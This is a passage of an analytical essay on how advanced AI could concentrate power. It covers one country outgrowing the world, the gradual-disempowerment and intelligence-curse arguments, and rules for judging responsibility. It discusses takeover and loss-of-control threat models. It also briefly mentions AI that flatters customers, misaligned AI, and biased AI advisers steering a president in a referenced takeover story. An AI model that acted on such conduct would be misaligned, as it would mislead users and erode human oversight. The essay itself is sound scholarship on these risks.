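Davidson is much more convinced by the objection that technology spreads. Other countries can copy discoveries that were difficult for the leader to make. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for much of the late twentieth century partly by adopting existing technology. Copying AI can be even easier. Davidson thinks OpenAI's announcement of its reasoning model o1, with a single graph of its performance, made similar systems much easier to build. Foreign developers can also train their models on the output of a model they pay to use, and engineers can take apart any chip or robot they buy.

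In the illustration, copying would shorten the smaller economy's lag. If the lag were one year instead of five by year 19.8, its size would be about 17 instead of 3.8.

The leading country's own companies would do much to spread its technology. Davidson describes American AI systems telling workers in Germany how to build robots with the machines already in their factories. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so American AI companies could earn far more by working with them than by operating only at home. If several AI companies competed for the work, the German manufacturers might keep most of the gains. Either way, the robots would be in Germany, where they could build more robots. Davidson therefore expects technology to spread widely unless a government prevents it.

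### Limits to growth and the resources of space

Growth must also stop somewhere. If neither economy in the illustration could grow beyond 100, the larger one would reach that limit after 19.8 years and the smaller one after 24.8. The larger economy would be far ahead for a few years, and then the two would be equal.

Davidson's second argument is that a leading country could use those years to claim resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured the rest could increase its output enormously, provided it had enough raw materials. He isn't sure whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of these resources, since the others would notice and might try to stop it. But even if a country could claim only a share equal to its share of output, one that temporarily produced 90% of world output could claim 90%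 of the solar system's energy and stay dominant permanently, even after everyone else had caught up technologically.

### What trying hard would involve

For its country to outgrow the rest of the world, a government would have to block sales that make that country richer. The table compares the effects of different policies, following Davidson's argument.

| Policy | Leader's output in the short run | Leader's later share of world output |
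|---|---|---|
| Build data centres and robot factories | Rises | Rises |
| Sell AI services and robots abroad | Rises | Falls, as buyers learn to make their own |
| Ban those sales | Falls | Rises |
| Stop trading outside its bloc | Falls | Rises, if the bloc already produces more than half of world output |

A government that only wanted prosperity would follow the first two policies. The last two make every country poorer but hurt other countries more, so they make sense mainly for a government that cares about its relative position. If a government knowingly gives up income year after year to keep other countries behind, it is using growth to dominate them.

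Security is the main alternative explanation for an export ban. A government may accept the lost income solely to keep a rival from building better weapons. Davidson thinks the most likely way for a bloc to outgrow the world is that the United States and its allies extend their existing export controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. They could extend the controls one step at a time, with a plausible security reason for each step, and end up with a policy of economic dominance that no government had ever adopted as a whole. Security would be a weaker explanation for controls that covered goods without military uses, or that applied to friendly democracies as well as rivals.

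Davidson doubts that the United States is coordinated enough to do this now. AI companies would lobby against losing customers, and many Americans would object to excluding other democracies and making the whole world poorer. A small group that had taken power in a coup could ignore both. Members of a bloc might also worry about being left behind later. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks that a common ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country would not have this problem because its government could stop any part from breaking away.

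The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest, and states that the Trump administration is preparing for "American AI dominance". But the means it names are faster innovation, new infrastructure and deregulation, which can help the United States grow without holding other countries back. A ban on selling AI to allies would be much stronger evidence of intent than the word "dominance".

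### A small country with a six-month lead

All of this assumes that other countries can copy fast enough to matter. Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that one side could gain a decisive lead even if AI improved gradually. He later objected, in the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, that Davidson had made the task sound too hard.

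Kokotajlo had in mind an intelligence explosion, in which AI keeps speeding up work on its own successors, as in the Apex story. If this made a country's technology advance at 100 times the normal speed, six months would equal about 50 years of ordinary progress. Human engineers elsewhere would still need months to reverse-engineer a new product, and by then it would be obsolete. Spying would also get harder, because AI systems would have replaced the researchers a spy could recruit. Kokotajlo thought that even a country as small as Israel could outgrow the rest of the world from a six-month lead, as long as nobody attacked or blockaded it.

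Davidson replied that the other countries would have powerful AI too. If China was six months behind and sold its systems in Europe, those systems would speed up copying there, and the copiers would also have the original product to learn from. Kokotajlo answered that AI six months behind would be hopelessly uncompetitive during an intelligence explosion. Davidson partly agreed, estimating that such a gap might equal a millionfold difference in effective compute and that German companies might then be too slow. But he expected software improvements to run out eventually, after which the followers would get equally good AI and might still have years of industrial growth in which to catch up.

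Their disagreement then depends largely on how fast robots and factories could multiply, since the leader would need more than half of the world's useful equipment before the others caught up. In a rough calculation in Davidson's post, a company with $1 trillion of equipment would need nine doublings to overtake the rest of the world, which has $400 trillion. That is one doubling a month if the company's lead lasts nine months. Davidson first estimated that equipment would take about a year to double just after the arrival of AGI. He later decided that he should have estimated the doubling time after the burst of software progress, when AI would be stronger and faster doubling more plausible. He still thought the company was unlikely to get ahead, but he was less confident than before.

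Davidson also asked why the winner in Kokotajlo's scenario would be Israel as a whole. An Israeli AI company free to trade with anyone would do most of its business abroad, so it might outgrow the world, but other Israeli businesses would not. For the whole country to pull ahead, its government would probably have to restrict trade or work very closely with the company. Kokotajlo did assume close cooperation, though he thought the company could succeed without it. He also expected a leading company to keep its best systems for itself and refuse to sell systems to anyone who might use them to compete in space. A large enough lead would make it much easier to stop others from copying the technology, but in his scenario somebody still withholds it on purpose.

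### Temporary leads and self-reinforcing ones

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) distinguishes a temporary lead from a lasting one. A first-mover advantage is a head start for a limited time. Sytsma calls a lead a decisive economic advantage if economic feedback keeps widening it until the follower has no realistic way to restore the balance. He defines this advantage as a capacity for dominance, separate from any political intent to use it.

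His model has a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of AI, in how widely they use it, and in hardware. The leader gets a head start of 3 to 24 months, which then fades. If neither side is short of hardware and better AI does not by itself speed up AI research, the gaps keep growing afterwards when

*β* × *ρ* > *c* × *d*.

Here *β* measures how strongly wider use improves the technology, for example by producing data, and *ρ* measures how strongly better technology widens its use. The yearly rates at which copying and catching up would close the gaps in technology and use are *c* and *d*. An intelligence explosion can make the gaps grow even when this condition does not hold, and so can the leader's reinvestment of its income in chips when hardware is scarce.

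The condition also helps explain Davidson's conclusion about trying hard. For example, if both gaps would close at a rate of 0.25 a year and *β* × *ρ* is 0.05, then *c* × *d* is 0.0625 and the lead is temporary. If the leader's government then halves the rate at which its technology spreads, *c* × *d* falls to about 0.03 and the lead starts to grow, even though AI works exactly as before.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The follower caught up in about a fifth of them. In about half, the leader's income per person reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. A longer head start made the eventual gap larger but barely changed how often the follower caught up. The size of a country's current lead is therefore weak evidence of whether the lead will last.

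Sytsma makes clear that these proportions aren't probabilities. He let the strength of AI's feedback on its own improvement range from −0.30 to 0.50, so a technology gap tended to widen by itself in about five of every eight draws. This was true of 96% of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap. The model also leaves out trade in goods and services between the two sides, which is central to Davidson's argument.

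The simulations are more useful for comparing policies. Sytsma tested a package of controls on the leader's chips and supply chains, imposed once the leader's income reached five times the follower's. At medium strength, the package prevented a hundredfold gap in 68% of cases without an intelligence explosion (a sample of only about 80), but in only 6% of cases with one. Imposing the controls earlier worked better, especially in cases with an intelligence explosion.

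*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a newsletter post about the report of the same name, points out that a country could match the leader's AI models without matching its economy. Britain's lead in machinery and America's in semiconductors both eroded, and the Chinese company DeepSeek appeared to come close to the best American models in January 2025 despite export controls. But a country with equally good models could still fall behind if it lacked the data centres and factories to use them widely, so the short lag between the best models and open-weight ones is only limited reassurance.

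### Rivals and nuclear weapons

Davidson deliberately left out military responses, which may be the largest gap in his argument. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told him that economic size does not give a country control over nuclear-armed countries. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times that of North Korea, yet the United States can't dictate terms to either. Davidson accepted that he had overlooked this. A country with nearly all of the world's output might eventually learn to disable its rivals' weapons, but using that ability would be an attack, so its rise would no longer be peaceful.

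Rivals might act before one country outgrows them. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. Both would grow fastest if they cooperated, but in the simplest version of the model they sabotage each other. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, warn that the mere expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage could drive an all-out race. A government might then restrict trade because it fears being outgrown, and its rival might be unable to distinguish this from an attempt to dominate.

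A country's share of world output also doesn't determine who holds power inside it. Voters in a democracy that produced 99% of world output could still remove their government, although foreigners would have little power over it. Power would be concentrated in a few people only if they also escaped domestic checks such as elections.

### The four questions

A government that builds data centres and lets its companies sell AI abroad is not necessarily trying to control other countries. A government that accepts lower income for years to keep every other country behind almost certainly wants superiority, and it is seeking control if it intends to use that superiority to dictate terms. A government that restricts only what a hostile rival could use in weapons might want only its own safety.

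Officials who read these analyses would know what success could bring, but they could not be practically certain of it, because nobody knows whether growth will become superexponential or how fast technology will spread. They would be like a company that knows it would dominate if it won a race but doesn't know whether it will win.

If the United States slowed down, China might well take the lead in AI, so whether there is a leader depends little on any one government. Whether the leader withholds its technology depends much more on which country it is, because China might choose differently from the United States in the same position. On Davidson's account, a leader that kept selling its technology would probably not outgrow the world. With a lead like the one Kokotajlo describes, ordinary commercial secrecy might be enough for the leader to do so, and a government's choice would matter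 less.

Davidson mostly uses "trying hard" to mean deliberate entrenchment. Export bans stop other countries from catching up, and claims on resources in space could preserve the leader's advantage even after others have matched its technology. A government might adopt either policy for another reason, such as security or energy. Keeping the bans after the danger had passed, or using the claims to shut other countries out of space, would be good evidence that it was now protecting its dominance.

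## Gradual disempowerment: loss of control with no one seizing it

A country that outgrew the rest of the world might still have to answer to its own voters. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that voters, along with workers and consumers, could lose that control even if no person or AI system tried to take it. One co-author, David Krueger, had previously objected to sorting AI risks into accidents and misuse. The work appeared at a machine learning conference that year as a position paper, which argues for a view rather than reporting an experiment.

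### Why institutions look after people

People influence governments and companies openly when they vote or choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think people also have a less visible influence, because every economy, state and culture so far has needed them to keep it going. A ruler who lets his subjects starve loses taxpayers and soldiers, and an employer who treats staff badly loses them to other employers. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that everyone's labour is valuable and nobody can confiscate it, even though a government can lock a worker up.

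If AI can do nearly all work more cheaply than people can, institutions will have less need to keep people healthy, educated and content. The laws that protect people might stay in force, but powerful organisations would lose much less by ignoring or repealing them.

Most people live on wages, and what they buy helps determine what companies make. If wages shrink as a share of income, companies will do better by selling to whoever has the money, and that could mostly be other companies that run on AI. People would also make fewer decisions inside companies. A firm whose managers check every purchase would be slower than a competitor that leaves purchasing to AI, so even managers who disliked the change would have a reason to go along with it.

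A state needs people to pay taxes, fight and staff its offices, and those people can resist by refusing. Davidson and colleagues worry that a plotter could exploit the loss of this check, but Kulveit and colleagues think losing it would matter even without a plotter. Politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing laws mean. They might come to see human decisions as slow, or as a security risk. Elections could continue but have less and less effect.

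Culture depends on people in a less obvious way. A community whose beliefs led its members to stop working or eating would not last, and its beliefs would usually disappear with it. Kulveit and colleagues point out that once AI did the work, this would no longer limit how far a culture can drift. AI could also produce most of the stories, songs and news that people see, and some of it might exploit their psychological weaknesses.

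### How a loss in one area spreads

Kulveit and colleagues argue that these losses reinforce one another. A company that pays a large part of a country's taxes can get rules that suit it, and those rules can let it replace more workers. People who have come to trust AI more than politicians may vote to give it more authority. The losses would be easier to reverse if they came one at a time, because citizens could then use the state to redistribute income, for example, or use their spending to support human writers.

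*Memetic Capture* (2026) puts culture first in this sequence because culture gives people the values they use to govern the economy and the state. It claims that social media recommendation algorithms have already shifted elections and eroded trust in institutions. But it cites only one work for this, from 2014, which can't establish much about the years since.

Tom Davidson, who wrote the analysis of one country outgrowing the rest, published the fullest critique of the paper in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes. In the discussion below it, he asks why the economy, culture and state, which start in good order, wouldn't keep one another that way. For example, a prosperous electorate can choose a government that keeps it prosperous. Feedback could therefore preserve people's influence as well as destroy it, so the paper's argument works only if something pushes the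 whole system off course. The most plausible candidate is falling demand for human work.

### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) concentrate on that push. They argue that governments and companies invest in people because people bring in taxes and profits and can threaten their hold on power. A state that expects to tax an engineer has a reason to pay for her schooling. Drago and Laine compare AI to oil, which gives a government an income that hardly depends on its citizens' work. Political scientists call a government that lives on such income a rentier state, and the tendency of resource-rich countries to do badly is known as the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect AI's effect to be stronger, because oil states still need people to run their armies and ministries, and their oil will eventually run out.

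A simplified budget shows how the incentive changes. Suppose a government taxes wages at 30% and all profits at 20%, and AI firms grow while wages fall. The amounts are illustrative, in billions of dollars a year.

| | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 600 | 300 | 60 |
| AI firms' profits | 50 | 900 | 2,700 |
| Other profits | 350 | 300 | 240 |
| Tax revenue | 260 | 330 | 606 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 69% | 27% | 3% |
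| Extra revenue if training raises all wages by 5% | 9 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| Extra revenue if a subsidy raises AI firms' profits by 2% | 0.2 | 3.6 | 10.8 |
| Revenue lost if a strike cuts wages by a tenth | 18 | 9 | 1.8 |
| Revenue lost if a company with half of all AI profits leaves | 5 | 90 | 270 |

The government's revenue more than doubles, so it could afford to treat its citizens far better, but its financial reasons for doing so almost disappear. If the training cost $8 billion a year, it would pay for itself at the start and lose about $7 billion a year at the end.

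Bargaining power also shifts from workers to the largest AI company. By the end, the strike would barely affect the government's accounts, but the government would lose 45% of its revenue if that company left. The company could probably get almost any law it wanted. If a thousand AI firms shared the same profits equally, none could make such a threat alone, but workers would be just as weak.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up an average of 11.5% of government revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. They write that the curse will be taking hold when other countries' budgets look more like those two. The measure is useful because anyone can check it, but it would count Norway as in danger even though Norwegians are among the best-off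 people in the world.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues for taxing AI before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. Such a tax would pay for public services but also make the government more dependent on AI firms. Davidson's notes describe a partial solution, in which the state would give everyone money from AI taxes, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. People would then have an income that did not depend on a new political decision every year.

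### What happened in oil states

The economist Paul Krugman calls the resource curse a "familiar though controversial proposition". Most published studies of its political effects find that resource wealth does harm, but some credible ones find no effect, an effect only under certain conditions, or a benefit.

The token tax paper says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. The claim about Oman is hard to reconcile with figures that Drago and Laine quote from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income from 1995 to 2014, just over $8,000 per person, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. Child deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 by 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

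Eibl and Hertog find that credible threats of revolt led most Gulf monarchies, including Oman, to build welfare states. Drago and Laine doubt that threats of revolt would work this way with AI. A ruler who bought off his subjects can go back to repressing them, and AI surveillance and armed drones could make a revolt hopeless.

Norway had a stable democracy and a capable civil service before it found oil, and it put its oil income into a fund now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries that were already relatively democratic did not.

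These exceptions suggest that oil money removes one reason for a government to look after its citizens, and that the outcome then depends on whether citizens have some other power over the government. This is fairly good news for established democracies and bad news for people who live under autocrats. However, Norwegians still run Norway's ministries, courts and army, and no oil state can do without its officials and soldiers as well as its taxpayers. We therefore can't learn from oil states what would happen if a government could.

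### Power that shifts and power that concentrates

The argument so far doesn't imply that a few people will end up in charge. Hadshar distinguishes power concentration from a power shift, in which many actors still hold power but none of them is human. For example, thousands of AI systems might run competing companies and ministries, and no person could overrule them. She thinks gradual disempowerment could lead to either outcome, and has no firm view on which is more likely.

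*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) represents effective human influence as a number from 0 (none) to 1 (strong). Disempowerment is permanent only if people lose their influence and every realistic means of getting it back. The number is shorthand for an argument, not part of a testable model, and it doesn't show how influence is distributed. A value of 0.1 could describe a world in which everybody has a little influence or one in which ten people have all that remains.

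A few people could end up in control only if AI systems kept doing what their owners wanted, because otherwise the owners would lose power too. Ownership would also have to be narrow, and everyone else would have to lose the ability to tax the owners or vote for limits on them. The owners would have to avoid competing so fiercely that they gave up control to their own AI systems. Davidson thinks an outcome like this is much more likely than all humans losing power. He points out that it would differ from a power grab, even if the result looked similar, because the people at the top would only have to let markets and culture take their course.

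Hadshar gave 80,000 Hours a reason to expect control by a few people. Today, a billionaire who wants more work done has to find people with the right skills who are willing to do it, and organisations become inefficient beyond a certain size. With AI, he could pay for more copies of the system. Rich people could buy more compute than others and get more done, which would make the link between wealth and power much stronger. In one future she describes, the United States still holds elections, but biased AI systems run by big technology companies help choose the candidates. The candidates compete to offer the best handouts, and a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment.

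### Would people notice and vote?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. These accounts include feedback that worsens the danger, but none that would slow it. He expects people to interpret what is happening, form coalitions and fight over it. The expectation of very powerful AI could alone cause upheaval, just as a rumour can start a run on a sound bank.

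Davidson adds that a slow process gives people time to understand it, and that they could use AI to help them respond. A coup might be over before anyone could stop it, so he would work on preventing coups first and leave much of the work on gradual disempowerment for later.

Kulveit and colleagues also ask whether people would notice, but their argument implies that noticing may not be enough, because people would be losing the means to act on what they saw. In the past, people who opposed a change could strike, refuse to fight or stop buying. These work best when somebody needs their labour or their money. Jedlička's historical comparisons, which he calls mainly heuristic, come from periods when governments and companies still needed people, so they can't show how well resistance would work once that need is gone. It therefore matters whether the danger becomes obvious while people still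 have bargaining power. Mass unemployment would be hard to miss, and it would probably start a political fight well before human labour became worthless.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, suggests that workers will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want while people still have jobs, and employment figures would not reveal the change. The study's evidence is about individual users, so it can't establish that such teams are outcompeting other workers or that any government or company has become less responsive as a result.

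### Would owners keep control?

Davidson thinks the economic part of the argument fails as Kulveit and colleagues state it. If wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. AI systems could invest the owners' money, and competition does not require anyone to let an AI own property. Even if AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax them. People with money would also decide which films and news to pay for, so they would keep considerable influence over culture.

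Kulveit replied in the comments that property and taxes both depend on a state willing to enforce them. Another defender of the paper added that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses his pension may not be able to. He also noted that most people in the United States and Canada then had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Another reader replied that such legal limits would restrict AI systems at least as much as people, and would mainly favour the few humans allowed to invest. That is a good answer to the fear of power shifting to AI systems, but it makes concentration of power among a few people look more likely.

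Kulveit argued that whoever produces most of the culture also shapes what people want to buy. His example was anonymous social media accounts run by people in India and Pakistan who have very little money but influence right-wing American debate. Davidson replied that humans would own the AI systems producing culture. Human ownership helps only if the owners care what their systems produce, and many may care only whether it sells.

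Kulveit also doubted that formal authority would continue to carry real power. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but the King has little say in how much they collect or how it is spent. A reader objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave way partly because they knew what had happened to others. The example shows that a title can outlast its power, but it is poor evidence that rulers lose power without a fight.

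The deeper disagreement is about whom AI systems in government would obey. Kulveit expects them to serve the institution's interests, with ministers approving decisions they no longer really make. If the systems obeyed the president personally, the country would be turning into a dictatorship, and he thinks officials and citizens would resist. Davidson asks why ministers would not foresee losing their say over decisions and change the systems' instructions. He accepts that most people could lose power even if AI did what its owners wanted, but he thinks the leaders of governments and AI companies would probably keep theirs unless the systems were misaligned, meaning they pursued something other than what the people in charge wanted. He also doubts that mild misalignment would last for years, since millions of fairly reliable AI systems could work on correcting it.

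Davidson even suggests that it could be a grave mistake *not* to hand decisions to well-aligned AI, because people are often selfish and incompetent. He may be right that AI would make better decisions, but people who could not take back control would still have lost power.

### Does someone have to choose each step?

Somebody has to dismiss the workers, install the AI adviser and sign the contract. Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. On this view, saying "nobody planned it" can overlook thousands of people who each made a choice.

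Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition punishes whoever holds back from replacing people with AI, so each decision to replace them can be sensible for the person making it. A shop that keeps its human staff may close, and its customers will go to a shop that replaced its staff. To change this result, someone has to change the conditions all shops face, for instance through a tax or a law.

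This reply works less well for the most powerful people. Davidson points out that only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and perhaps dozens of people control them. These people would meet repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier, and truthful AI advisers could warn them that they were about to lose control. He finds it hard to see how the American and Chinese leaders and the heads of the laboratories would all let that happen.

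One of the paper's authors replied that leaders might accept it knowingly. A leader could choose to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and let his AI do as it pleases afterwards. Each leader who took such a deal would put pressure on the others to do the same. Even leaders who wanted to cooperate would have to agree on how to split the gains, and no split is obviously correct.

Davidson then tried to build the strongest case himself. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms adapting their models. In his scenario, customers prefer AI that flatters them and adopt new ideologies in which giving up control is fine. Rival governments can't verify each other's promises because neither trusts the other's AI to inspect its systems. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still guessed that all humans losing power despite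 alignment being solved was about ten times less likely than either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He made this guess after a couple of days' work, and nobody has data that could confirm it.

### The four questions

Gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone seeking control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this kind of loss of control as unintentional and involving many agents. Companies want profit, governments want growth and security, and customers want convenience. If the process ends with a few people in control, some of them may have wanted influence, but they need not have wanted to rule.

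Executives and officials have had a public warning since January 2025. The outcome is far from practically certain, so a government that ignored the warning would at most be reckless. A shopkeeper who replaces one cashier is hardly even negligent, because her choice makes almost no difference and she could not be expected to prevent the outcome.

Individual actors are most clearly replaceable in this case. If one company refused to automate, another would take its customers, and if one country refused, it might fall behind. The governments of the United States and China are the main exceptions. Either could change the incentives for a large part of the industry, and together they could probably change the outcome.

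The result also becomes hard to reverse without anyone entrenching it, because people no longer have anything that powerful organisations need. Deliberate entrenchment would begin if the owners of AI companies saw this happening and used their new influence to block a tax, a wider distribution of shares or a law that would give people some of their bargaining power back.

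## Rules for drawing the line, tested on the cases

Gradual disempowerment is the last and least planned of the eight cases. The table compares all eight on the same four questions, with the two takeover stories in one row.

| Case | Did anyone aim at control? | Did anyone foresee it? | Would it have happened without them? | Did anyone deliberately entrench it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover scenarios | Reeves, yes, but not at first; Apex's executives, clearly by 2035 | Reeves, yes; Apex, unclear | Possibly, under another director or another leading company | Yes, though Apex perhaps only late |
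| OpenAI | Of the company, yes; of society, no evidence | Yes, in 2017 | Some company would very probably lead | Uncertain |
| Restricted models | Of access, yes; of the field, no evidence | The immediate gap, yes; a lasting one, as a risk | Some developer would probably be a gatekeeper | Mostly no |
| Google search | Of its market, yes | Yes | Some search engine would probably dominate, but perhaps not for so long | Yes, a court found |
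| Pricing software | Usually not | Depends on what the seller knew | In some markets, one seller could have prevented it | Not in the experiments; possibly at RealPage |
| AI chips and data centres | Of markets, sometimes; of society, no evidence | As a risk | Some small group would probably own most of the hardware | In part, through exclusive terms |
| One country outgrowing the rest | Only if it holds others back in order to dictate terms | As a result of success | Some country would lead, but might not withhold its technology | Yes, if it blocks copying for that purpose |
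| Gradual disempowerment | Not necessarily | As a risk, since 2025 | Yes, unless the US or China changed course | Not at first |

Nobody planned any of these cases from start to finish. How they rank depends on the question we ask. The takeover stories come first if we ask who aimed at control, but the evidence of deliberate entrenchment is much stronger for Google than for OpenAI or the restricted models. On replaceability, somebody would probably have held the position anyway in most cases, but the holder often had a real choice about what to do with it.

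### Intent

The simplest rule is to call a concentration of power planned if somebody sought control. By this rule, Reeves's coup is planned and gradual disempowerment is not, and almost everyone would classify them the same way.

The rule fails when people want control and don't get it. Musk asked for initial control of OpenAI in 2017 and left a few months later. Zuckerberg wrote that it was better to buy than compete, but a judge found that Meta had no monopoly. The rule also fails when people have control they didn't seek. If careless training produced the bias in Apex's advisers, the company could steer a president in 2032 without anyone there intending it.

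One way to repair the rule is to count foreseen side effects as intended, as Judge Hand did with Alcoa. The rule then covers a supplier that knows its customers will soon have no alternative. But it also treats the developers that restricted their models in 2026 the same as a company that wanted to deny honest defenders access. Intent is a poor measure of how concentrated power has become, though it matters a great deal for judging people.

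### Replaceability

Under the second rule, a result is structural if it would have happened without the people who caused it. The rule works well for gradual disempowerment. It also works well for any single AI developer, because other developers are ready to take its customers.

This rule works badly for Reeves, because a coup doesn't become structural just because somebody else would have staged it. It also works badly for the German petrol stations, where a single seller could apparently have prevented the result, even though it could have come about without anyone planning it.

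Lawyers would object to using the rule as an excuse. Barry and Ferracioli point out in *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice* that law and legal theory widely reject the idea that people are liable only for harm that would not have happened without them. Suppose Alice and Helen each light a fire big enough to burn down Tony's house, and the fires join. Each can say the house would have burned anyway, but the law holds both liable.

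Some courts and legal theorists use a different test, under which an act contributes to a harm if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that were together enough to cause the harm. Suppose ten companies in a town replace their staff with AI, and any seven doing so would have been enough to ruin the local economy, but six would not. The other nine would have done the damage without any one company. But each company belongs to a group of seven that would not have been enough without it, so all ten contributed.

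On this test, Altman's 2015 argument that someone would build the technology anyway does not relieve OpenAI of responsibility for what it built, though the prediction may be right. Knowing that a company is replaceable is therefore more useful for choosing a remedy than for assigning blame. If the next company would do the same thing, punishing the first one achieves little, and a government has to change the incentives that all the companies face.

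### Conduct

A third rule is to judge power by how people gained or kept it. Judge Mehta used this rule to condemn Google's contracts but not the lead it had earned. The rule also picks out Reeves's secret loyalties, the use of landlords' confidential data in RealPage's software, and Anthropic's withdrawn policy on people training competing systems. A contract or a line of code is usually easier to prove than a motive. Because the rule applies to acts, one part of a company's history can count as fair and another as unfair.

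But it does not cover power that people gain by acceptable means. A shopkeeper who replaces a cashier breaks no rule, and two pricing programs that never communicate have no agreement between them. Apex's seats on the council were lawful. A country could outgrow the rest of the world without attacking anyone or violating an international norm.

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young gives a general explanation for this gap in *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005). She argues that blame treats a wrong as a departure from a background that everyone accepts as normal, but sometimes the background itself is unjust. Her example is the clothing industry. The American retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes through an American importer, which passed the requirements to an exporter in the Philippines. The exporter hired a contractor, which used many small factories and people working at home.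 The factory owners may be near bankruptcy and say that they can't afford better conditions. The retailer and its customers have more power or benefit more, but they never deal with the workers.

Young calls this structural injustice. It exists when many people, each pursuing their own goals within accepted rules, together put large groups under a constant threat of domination or deprivation while giving others power or plenty. In her view, everyone whose actions contribute to the process shares a responsibility to change it, even though they did not direct it or intend the result. This responsibility is mainly forward-looking, and it does not replace blame. A factory manager who hires thugs to beat workers is still guilty of a crime, but convicting him does not release the other contributors from their responsibility to change the process.

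Young's account suits gradual disempowerment well. The shopkeeper deserves no blame for replacing one cashier, but she can still have a duty to support a tax or law that would change the incentives for all shops. Young also held that people who have more power, or who benefit more from the injustice, should do more to remedy it. By that standard, the heads of leading AI companies and the American and Chinese governments have by far the largest share of that duty.

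Barry and Ferracioli object that Young's account focuses so much on the future that it is too lenient on people who do nothing. Suppose people who could easily fix an injustice ignore it for twenty years. If Young does not count past failures, these people owe no more at the end than at the beginning, so they have little reason to act. If she does count them, her account comes much closer to ordinary liability. I think she should count them. An official who ignores a clear public warning for years is better described as reckless than as one participant among millions. So a process that was nobody's fault at first can become somebody's fault as the evidence builds up.

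### Position

The fourth rule measures how much power nobody can check, regardless of how anyone got it. The Digital Markets Act works roughly this way, using company size as the measure. The rule handles several cases that a test of conduct can't. By 2035, Apex's executives hold their seats lawfully but can determine almost every decision. TSMC has no ready substitute, even if it won its customers fairly.

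The best foundation for this rule is the philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of domination. By Pettit's definition, which Gädeke quotes in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, one person dominates another to the extent that they can interfere, "on an arbitrary basis", in certain choices the other can make, even if they never have and don't plan to. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) explains, a slaveholder who leaves the people he enslaves alone still dominates them, because he could interfere whenever he liked. Pettit therefore holds that reducing domination requires outside checks, and that kindness and self-restraint do almost nothing to reduce it.

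Brockman and Sutskever reasoned similarly in 2017, when they worried about the control Musk could have rather than the control he said he wanted. The argument also applies to the restricted models of 2026. If no outside body can review a developer's refusal to give a hospital access, the hospital depends on the developer's goodwill, even if the developer has so far treated every applicant fairly.

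The main objection is that a mere capacity to interfere is far too common. The political theorist Keith Dowding points out that some group of people could always stop any given person from doing something if they joined forces. By that standard, everybody is dominated all the time. Pettit and his co-author List replied that a group can dominate only if it is organised to act as one. Thomas Simpson found this hard to reconcile with another part of the theory, according to which citizens have the power to check a tyrant even without such organisation.

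Frank Lovett, who shares Pettit's general approach, has a more useful reply. He distinguishes a group that could conceivably act together from a "latent team", whose members have already solved the problem of coordinating or are about to. Students in a lecture hall could drive their professor out, but no student expects the others to join in, so the professor can ignore the possibility. A homeless man who enters an expensive restaurant to use the toilet can't ignore the diners, because each can count on the others and the staff to help remove him.

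This distinction helps classify the ownership of AI chips. Together, the five largest owners could cut off almost any developer. But they compete for developers' business, and none can count on the rest to refuse a customer, so they are probably not a latent team. A government order or a shared blacklist could quickly make them one without changing who owns the chips, and a regulator that tracked only their market shares would not notice. In the pricing experiments, by contrast, each seller had little power alone, but the programs learned to punish price cuts, which let the two sellers coordinate.

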